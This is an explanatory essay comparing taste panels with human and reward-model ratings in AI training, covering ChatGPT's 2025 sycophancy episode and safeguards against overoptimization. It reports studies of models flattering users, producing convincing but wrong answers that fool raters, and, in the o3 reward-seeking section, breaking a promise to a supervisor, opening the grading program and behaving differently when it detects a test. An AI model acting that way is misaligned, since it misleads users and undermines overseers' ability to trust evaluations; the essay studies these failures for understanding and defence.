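The expert testers resembled a trained panel. They were a small group who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and they looked for changes in behaviour. The A/B test was closer to a consumer panel. The testers' findings and the A/B results don't contradict each other. If a company adds sugar to a drink, its trained panel will report a sweeter drink, and its consumer panel may like it more.

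A trained panel would have scored flattery as one of its attributes, using a shared scale and reference samples. OpenAI's testers had only a general impression, so they had no score to compare with the A/B results. The A/B test recorded approval and return visits, which can rise because answers are more useful or more flattering.

To measure sycophancy, a developer needs test questions where it already knows the user is wrong, because a user with a bad business plan can't tell from the praise whether it is deserved. Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

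Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' vibe checks. He is right about this launch, but OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so it is hard to know how much weight their impressions deserve in general.

### What became of the promised changes?

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised several changes. Its later system cards (safety reports on new models) and *Model Release Notes* show what happened to some of them.

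| Promise in spring 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores published for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch | Blocking alignment tests before wider internal use of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for interested users | No mention in release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 |
| Announce small updates and their known limitations | Notes announce changes in tone, but the 2026 entries list no known limitations |
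| Let users choose among personalities | Users can select a base style and tone |
| Give long-term satisfaction much more weight | No mention in the release notes |

The clearest progress was in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for answers in conversations resembling real use, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less often among paying users.

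OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the score is another proxy. A model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that a grader detects. It is unclear from the card whether the same grader produced both the training rewards and the test results.

By the time of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, includes similar tests but has no section on sycophancy. The company may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

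The same card describes a launch decision similar to the one in April 2025. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7 percent for the previous default model to 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments, so it launched the model and promised to keep monitoring it. Both times, OpenAI gave results from real users more weight than a warning, but this time the online experiments measured harmful replies directly, which is much better evidence than whether users liked the model.

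The blocking tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were part of the company's response to Astra's hacking abilities, so they don't show that a flattering personality would now stop a launch. Commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the less flattering GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

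### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Well before the update, researchers had shown that human ratings can reward sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

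The researchers then wrote prompts containing 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters were judging someone else's mistake, so flattery of the rater can't explain their errors. Many probably couldn't tell which answer was true, since they had no internet access.

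In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 2,405 Americans reacted when an adviser either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Two of the three experiments used imagined conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophantic advice, on seven-point scales, for one of the imagined-conflict experiments and the live chatbot experiment.

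| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

The advice that people rated more highly made them less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of participants who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. The 2025 preprint of the same title had already reported the higher ratings and the reduced willingness to repair conflicts. It suggested that sycophantic answers may reduce this willingness because they mention the other person less often.

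A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A tester who checks only tone could therefore miss the harmful part of a sycophantic answer, and users may miss it too. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, although Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them.

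The experiments had no neutral adviser, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live experiment, some participants may also have been right about their conflicts and deserved the support. The imagined conflicts didn't have this problem, and the effects were larger there. All the ratings came soon after the advice, so the study doesn't show whether people later regretted following it.

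### How sycophantic are current models?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's actions 51 percent of the time on average.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate sycophancy from deserved agreement. It tested 14 models on messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory plausible, although OpenAI had found that memory worsened sycophancy only in some cases.

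Three collections of human choices showed only a weak preference for agreement. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was the more agreeable one in 28 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20 percent, with ties in the rest. But when an Arena user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap grew from 9 to 23 points. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries, the less agreeable answer to such claims won slightly more often. How strongly ratings reward flattery therefore depends on the raters and the subject.

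Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that studies usually rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against human perceptions of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their judge, which matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 answers.

### Was it overoptimization?

Lambert calls the episode "partially bog-standard over-optimization" and also blames OpenAI for training on user data without enough controls. But OpenAI published no curve that rises and then falls like those in the gold-model experiments. Adding the thumbs signal also changed the proxy, so the model may have become worse because the new target was worse, not because OpenAI optimized for it too much.

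In the invented example, giving thumbs ratings a weight of 0.4 makes the combined reward higher for the flattering answer than for the honest one from the start. Light tuning, with a KL penalty weight of 1, raises the share of flattering answers from 50 to 55 percent, and harder tuning raises it to 69 percent. The share of honest answers never rises, so there is no peak to overshoot. A taste panel would produce the same result if the company replaced many of its members with people who liked much sweeter drinks.

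Earlier experiments don't settle the question. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n selection, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards users' preferences, and it repeated more of their mistakes.

Other parts of training can matter as much as ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models did not learn from thumbs ratings, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's new signal as a cause, but it suggests that the fresher data in the update could have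 contributed.

The published evidence best supports the explanation that OpenAI combined its reward signals badly, then ran a launch test that favoured the same flaw. Overoptimization may have made the problem worse. OpenAI could check this by measuring usefulness and sycophancy in versions saved at several points during training. If the answers improved before getting worse, the company trained for too long, but if they got worse from the start, stopping earlier would only have reduced the damage.

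## Where does the comparison between tasters and AI raters break down?

Unlike tasters reporting what they like, raters can be wrong when they judge whether an AI's answer is true. This difference and several others limit what AI developers can learn from taste panels. Most of these differences make optimizing against ratings riskier in AI than in food, but some give AI developers checks that food companies lack.

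### Raters can be mistaken

A taster who gives a drink 7 today may give it 5 tomorrow, but nobody can show that either score was false. A rater who approves a wrong answer has made a mistake. Adding tasters to a consumer panel brings its results closer to the market's tastes, but adding raters can make the majority's verdict less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each rater independently has a 55 percent chance of recognizing the correct one of two answers. A majority of 101 raters will then be right about 84 percent of the time. If a misleading argument lowers each rater's chance to 45 percent, the majority will be right only about 16 percent of the time.

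A developer can check AI raters' judgments against an answer key, but no such key exists for how much people like a product. The comparison with tasters works best for qualities such as tone and tact, where users' opinions are most of what matters.

### An answer can argue for itself

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on predicted approval makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the first model's choices with correct answers that several people had worked out without a time limit, and ran an average of 34 automatic tests on each program.

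The rewards used in training were weaker than these checks. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct judgements.

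| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 percent | 46.7 → 70.2 percent |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 percent | 41.0 → 65.1 percent |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 percent | 29.6 → 47.9 percent |

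Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second case, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Overall approval rose by only 6 points in that case, while approval of wrong answers rose by 24, so the readers probably also rejected more correct answers.

After training, the first model's wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The second model wrote tangled code, so the students had to rely on their own simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the program written before training. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

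A recipe can't persuade tasters to like a drink. Labels and advertisements can, but a blind test removes them. A developer can't easily remove the persuasion from an AI's answer, because users often want the explanation as well as the conclusion.

### How much of this result survives criticism?

Other researchers later examined the code and reported that the reward models had received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model had received only the start of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too short to settle the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Neither model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except sounding convincing. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

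The critics repeated the experiment with the Arena-based reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy improved little but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

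Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone, and that cutting long texts is common in popular training software.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and take roughly 15 minutes to read, but the human readers had only three minutes. The reply is weaker for the language model, because a developer who wants correct answers would not normally withhold the text. The question-answering results therefore show what can happen when neither side can check the facts, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

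The programming result is stronger. Its reward was an openly weak test, and even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the shortened texts explained most of the effect. But they didn't rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human judgements, so nobody knows how well people would have judged the corrected model's answers. The shopping chatbots that invented product features are separate evidence that training on immediate approval can reward false claims, although simulated customers gave the ratings.

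### A model can aim at the grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because when the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to do the intended task.

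In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following its grader or its users by changing what it had learned about their preferences. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy wrote in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader. The documents had to include users' preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it.

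The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more on average. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set users against developers instead, the results changed much less over the run.

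The researchers also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87 percent was close to the late version's rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so it already broke promises and didn't learn to do so from them. It stopped in most cases after learning that the grader favored honesty.

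Models that had learned to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3 and found no such change. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication attempt was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to generalize from o3 to every model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that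 any of them will arise.

### Why a recipe has no counterpart to reward-seeking

Training and recipe testing both work by selection, and selection can spread traits that nobody wanted. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = selection + transmission

Selection is the part of the change that comes from some answers becoming more likely than others. Transmission is the part that comes from changes in the trait within the answers. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a round of training makes each of these 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 24 percent, and the whole 4-point increase comes from selection.

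A drinks company could cause the same kind of change. If its sweeter prototypes happen to be redder, choosing the sweeter ones will make the drink redder too. But the drink has the same composition whether a panel or a customer drinks it, and that composition can't change in response to a new panel.

A model's traits can include a strategy, such as looking for signs of how its work will be graded. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that selection favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Looking for the grader's preferences can earn rewards on many different tasks, so training may favour it even if no developer intended it. The closest parallel among consumer goods is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software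 on purpose, whereas o3's tendency to look for the grader's preferences grew during training.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick that suits one task is useless on the next. This is still a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common. If it works on large models, developers could remove the cause of an unwanted trait instead of only penalizing its symptoms.

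### A larger search

A language model can produce far more answers than a food company can produce recipes. Campbell's tested 45 spaghetti sauces, and PepsiCo reportedly made 3,000 formulations of Crystal Pepsi by varying a limited list of ingredients. A language model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. Developers also train models on far more tasks than any company has recipes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 training environments with 2.2 million tasks in fields from software to healthcare.

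A larger search has more chances to find an answer that the grader scores too highly. If a sugar curve predicts the wrong optimum, the company can find out by serving one drink, but a reward model may have errors where nobody thinks to check. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) also reports that early reward models often predicted only 60 to 75 percent of the human choices that developers had held back for testing.

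Training doesn't explore this whole space. In a small simulated world, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model adopted a new kind of action only if the action succeeded at least once in enough of its groups of attempts. If a way to fool the grader appears in one answer out of 100,000, a run that samples 10,000 answers has about a 10 percent chance of producing it at least once, while a run that samples 10 million should produce it about 100 times. Short training runs are therefore somewhat protected against rare exploits, though not against common ones such as flattery.

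### More requests than any test can cover

Every bottle of a drink is nearly the same, so a good test of one batch applies to the next. A chatbot, however, responds to requests its developers have never seen, and its average score can be high despite rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 questions has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. At 100 million requests a day, the chatbot would give 10,000 dangerous answers.

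A test with 30,000 questions would find at least one such answer 95 percent of the time, but only if its questions resembled users' requests. Lambert and Calandra caution that the choices used to train reward models don't match what end users ask. They mention that Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. A model trained on a few examples of dangerous requests can learn to avoid a word even when the request is harmless. A cola recipe doesn't have this problem because it doesn't have to generalize to new requests.

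### Mistakes that stay hidden

Customers who dislike a drink stop buying it, and Coca-Cola restored its old formula after 79 days. AI users can react even faster when they notice a fault, as they did when ChatGPT began flattering them. But someone who gets a plausible wrong answer about tax law may never find out. They may come back because the answer was clear and friendly, and their continued use then counts as evidence of quality.

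Food also has properties that customers can't detect, such as vitamin content or low-level contamination. Companies test for these in a laboratory instead of asking taste panels, and AI developers can do something similar when a computer can check an answer.

### Checks that food companies lack

Wen and colleagues tried this kind of check in a further experiment, training models on true correctness instead of predicted approval. When a program checks answers by running tests, a confident-sounding explanation doesn't affect the result. The models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

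Checking by computer can protect against persuasion, but a weak check can still reward faulty programs. The two easy tests in the main experiment were automatic, and they rewarded programs that failed harder tests. Models may also attack the check itself. Højmark and colleagues report that some versions of o3 searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

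AI raters can also improve with tools and time. They can run code and look up sources for factual answers. People without a time limit settled reliable answers to the passage questions, while readers with three minutes were often wrong. Extra time helps tasters less, because they can't look up how much they like a drink and may lose sensitivity if they keep tasting it.

Developers can also predict some side effects of training before they appear. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how fast a behaviour will spread as

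change per batch = k × π × A

where π is how common the behaviour already is, A is how much more reward than average it earns, and k is a constant for the training method. A habit found in 20 percent of answers with an advantage of 0.05 will at first spread twice as fast as one found in 1 percent with an advantage of 0.5. A related equation, with k fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The developers used such predictions to change the reward and reduce unwanted habits, including unnecessary formatting.

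Finally, a developer can test identical copies of a model millions of times at low cost, and, unlike tasters, the copies don't tire. If a model fails on 1 percent of requests of a certain kind, 1,000 tests measure that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and a million tests reduce the error to 0.01 points. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each o3 version for their coding-style tests, but a food company can't make copies of a taster that differ only in what they have read.

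Making such a test larger doesn't help if the model recognizes it. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and submitted the code the user would want. More results like that would measure more precisely how the model behaves when it detects a test, which may differ from how it behaves with users.

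## Which safeguards limit overoptimization?

No panel or reward model is accurate enough to optimize against without limit. Companies and AI developers can reduce the damage from overoptimization by limiting how far a product or model changes from its starting point, using several judges, collecting new ratings as it changes, checking the judges, and releasing it to a few people first. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards in AI, usually with another model in place of human raters. The main argument for comparing every new AI model version with a fixed original, and for releasing models in stages, is an analogy with product testing.

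### Comparing with the original

A company that changes a recipe in small steps should compare each new version with the original, not just with the previous version. Suppose each change lowers liking by 0.1 points, and the company rejects a new recipe only if it scores at least 0.3 points lower than the one before. Ten changes can then lower liking by a full point without the company rejecting any of them.

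Noise makes this slightly less certain. If the difference between two mean scores has a standard error of 0.15, a true loss of 0.1 will measure as 0.3 or more about 9 percent of the time, so the company would reject about 9 percent of such changes. If it compared each version with the original instead, it would have a 50 percent chance of detecting a total loss of 0.3 points and a 91 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.5.

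Customers may not notice small steps either. In *New Coke, Mixture Perception, and the Flavor Balance Hypothesis*, Dubow and Childs (1998) tested mixtures of Coca-Cola Classic and Coke II, the renamed New Coke. Tasters largely did not notice gradual changes, and Dubow argued that Coca-Cola would have succeeded if it had changed its formula gradually. The company had considered this but feared that people would notice slight differences and exaggerate them. The same result suggests a risk for a company that is cheapening its recipe, since customers may not complain until the product has changed a great deal.

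The usual example is Schlitz, once the best-selling beer in the United States. According to Beer Connoisseur's *Schlitz*, its president cut the brewing time from 25 days to 15 in stages, replaced some of the malted barley with corn syrup and switched to cheaper hop pellets. He apparently believed that drinkers would not notice each slight change. In 1973 the company's market share was growing faster than its two main rivals' shares, so its sales showed little sign of trouble. By 1980 a smaller rival, Pabst, had overtaken it. Schlitz returned to traditional brewing, but Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing* reported in 1985 that the beer had never shed its poor reputation and had only 1 percent of the US market. Pabst later bought the brand and has stopped making the beer, as Rascoe (2026) reported in *Milwaukee's Schlitz Beer says goodbye after 177 years*.

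Schlitz's decline had causes other than gradual changes to its beer. A new additive made white flakes form in the beer, and the company recalled 10 million bottles. It also ran advertisements that viewers found menacing. Time dates the change in taste to 1974, which seems more like one abrupt change than a gradual one. Beer Connoisseur reports no taste tests from those years, so it is unclear whether a comparison with the old beer would have warned the company in time.

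AI developers can keep a fixed reference more easily than brewers can. Beer goes stale, so a brewer has to make a new batch from the old recipe, perhaps with different barley. A developer can store an exact copy of a model and have raters compare its answers with those of each new version. But once nearly all raters prefer the new model, the developer can learn little about further changes from this comparison, and also needs a more recent reference.

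### Limits on KL divergence

The KL penalty in RLHF works like a fixed reference as long as the developer keeps measuring from the same starting model. If each round of training starts from the last tuned model and measures from there, small movements add up. The best tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Using that model as the new starting point, with the same rewards, multiplies the probability by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds it is proportional to

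p₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is what a single round with a penalty weight of β/k would produce.

In the earlier example, where β = 1 and the reward model gives the two answers scores of 2 and 1, one round raises the share of the higher-scoring answer from 50 to 73 percent. After four rounds it reaches 98 percent, the same as after a single round with β = 0.25. Each round moves the model by a KL divergence of at most 0.11, but the final model is 0.60 from the original.

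Even a penalty measured from the original model can worsen the final result. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against small reward models. They had reversed a quarter of the reward models' training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. A KL penalty alone eliminated overoptimization only at a weight of 0.2, which also noticeably reduced the final gold score.

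The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that raters have often compared answers from a different model than the one being tuned, so the reward model may be unreliable even near the starting point. Developers also want the model to move far from that point where the improvement is real.

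Because KL divergence is an average, it can also miss large changes in rare answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses and tuning raises this to once in 100. If the other answers keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only

0.01 log 100 + 0.99 log(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036

A developer could easily allow that much movement without realizing that dangerous answers had become a hundred times as common.

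### Using several judges

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can combine several of them so that an answer can't win just because one model overrates it. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data but with different random starting values. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. In this invented example, one reward model greatly overrates answer A.

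| Answer | Five judges' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 4.3 |

The mean favours A, while the two cautious methods favour B.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model when the labels were accurate, and by up to about 75 percent when a quarter were wrong. The cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but averaging the ensemble's scores still led to it when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed when the penalty was used alone, prevented it with almost no loss of performance.

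A gold model supplied the labels in these experiments, which seemed to nearly solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used human choices for two of their three tasks and found that ensembles helped less. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models per task. Reward models of the same size predicted held-out labels about equally well, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

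This variety made ensembles more useful. When the researchers used best-of-n to choose summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3 percent of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90 percent for one whose members came from five separate runs. These percentages may be too high because a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judged the comparisons. The reinforcement learning tests showed more overoptimization when the judge had not been trained on those preferences.

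Some errors were common to every reward model in the ensemble. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50 percent of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers instead rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all misjudge unfamiliar answers in the same direction, so their scores agree even when they are wrong.

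Later researchers have made ensembles cheaper, for instance by adding several scoring layers to one network or averaging the parameters of several reward models, as *UMM-RM* (2025) recounts. But a cheaper ensemble can still have shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

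J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In the tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent judges.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a developer can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives a long answer one point too many, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer were one point better. To find the error, the developer needs an outside check, such as a computer test or a person who can look up the facts. A sensory panel has the same problem when all its members' ratings drift in the same direction.

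Ensembles still helped modestly in their test on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and up to five judges were used to pick one. Five judges together picked a correct solution about 3 percentage points more often than single judges on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including the cautious methods that had done well for Coste and colleagues, was reliably better than the plain mean. Only 3 percent of the language model's solutions were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between methods.

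### Collecting fresh ratings as the model changes

Another approach is to pause optimization and have raters score the model's new answers. A drinks company does this when it makes the drink its liking curve predicts will be best, serves it to a panel and refits the curve with the new scores. If the curve was wrong about that drink, the new scores correct it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers from the latest version of a language model with 410 million parameters. The researchers then trained a new reward model and tuned the language model against it. They repeated most experiments eight times with different random seeds.

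After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. When each round started from the original model, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked best, probably in part because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pool was four times as large as a single round's data. But using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse with no more data than in the first round, so comparing the model's current answers helped too.

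The starting point for each round mattered as much as the data.

| Where each round started | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original model | Least overoptimization |
| Partway between the last round's starting point and its tuned model | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover |
| The last tuned model | Overoptimized again in the second round, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth |

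Better ratings were not enough to repair a model that was already overoptimized. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of answers a heavily tuned model gives, which leaves less to choose from. Returning to the original model avoids the problem but discards any useful progress from earlier rounds. Starting from a compromise between the original and tuned models worked better with a larger reward model, so this approach may become more competitive as reward models improve.

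This is the best experimental support in AI for going back to a fixed original, although it concerns where training starts, not which model raters use for comparison. The experiment's judge was also unrealistically consistent. Human raters may change their standards between rounds, and pooling their data would then mix those standards unless the developer used repeated items to check for drift.

### Testing the reward model before using it

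Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it prefers the better of two answers on a set of test questions. However, a good test score often fails to predict how good a model tuned against that reward model will be. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, explains that a reward model also has to be reliable for the answers that optimization produces. Those answers may be quite unlike the test answers.

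Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied which kinds of test are more informative. They took 14 reward models and used each to choose among 1,024 answers to every problem in a set of 500 mathematics problems. For each reward model, they then measured

γ = area between the proxy and true-value curves / area under the true-value curve

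where the curves show how each score changes with more optimization. A γ of zero means that the two curves coincide. Measuring it took more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so a cheap test that predicts γ would be valuable.

The researchers compared 16 test designs by r², the share of the variation in γ that the test scores explained. These are four of their results for one of the two language models they used.

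| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The design in the first row comes from RewardBench, a popular benchmark. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well just by preferring short answers. The better designs make correct and wrong answers look alike, and use several of each from different models. Similarly, asking a taster to tell yoghurt from milk doesn't show whether they can choose between two near-final yoghurt recipes.

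Optimizing the benchmark can also lead to overoptimization. One benchmark design had an r² of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the results of reinforcement learning, while another reached more than 0.83 with those results. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to use γ as a tool rather than as the goal. They compared only 16 designs using 14 reward models, so the top design's lead may be partly due to luck. They chose mathematics because its answers are clearly right or wrong, so their rankings of the designs may not apply to tone or tact.

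### Releasing to a few people first

A limited release at least reduces the number of people affected when other checks fail. Companies do this with test markets, where customers spend their own money, see the advertisements and can buy the product again, none of which happens in a taste test.

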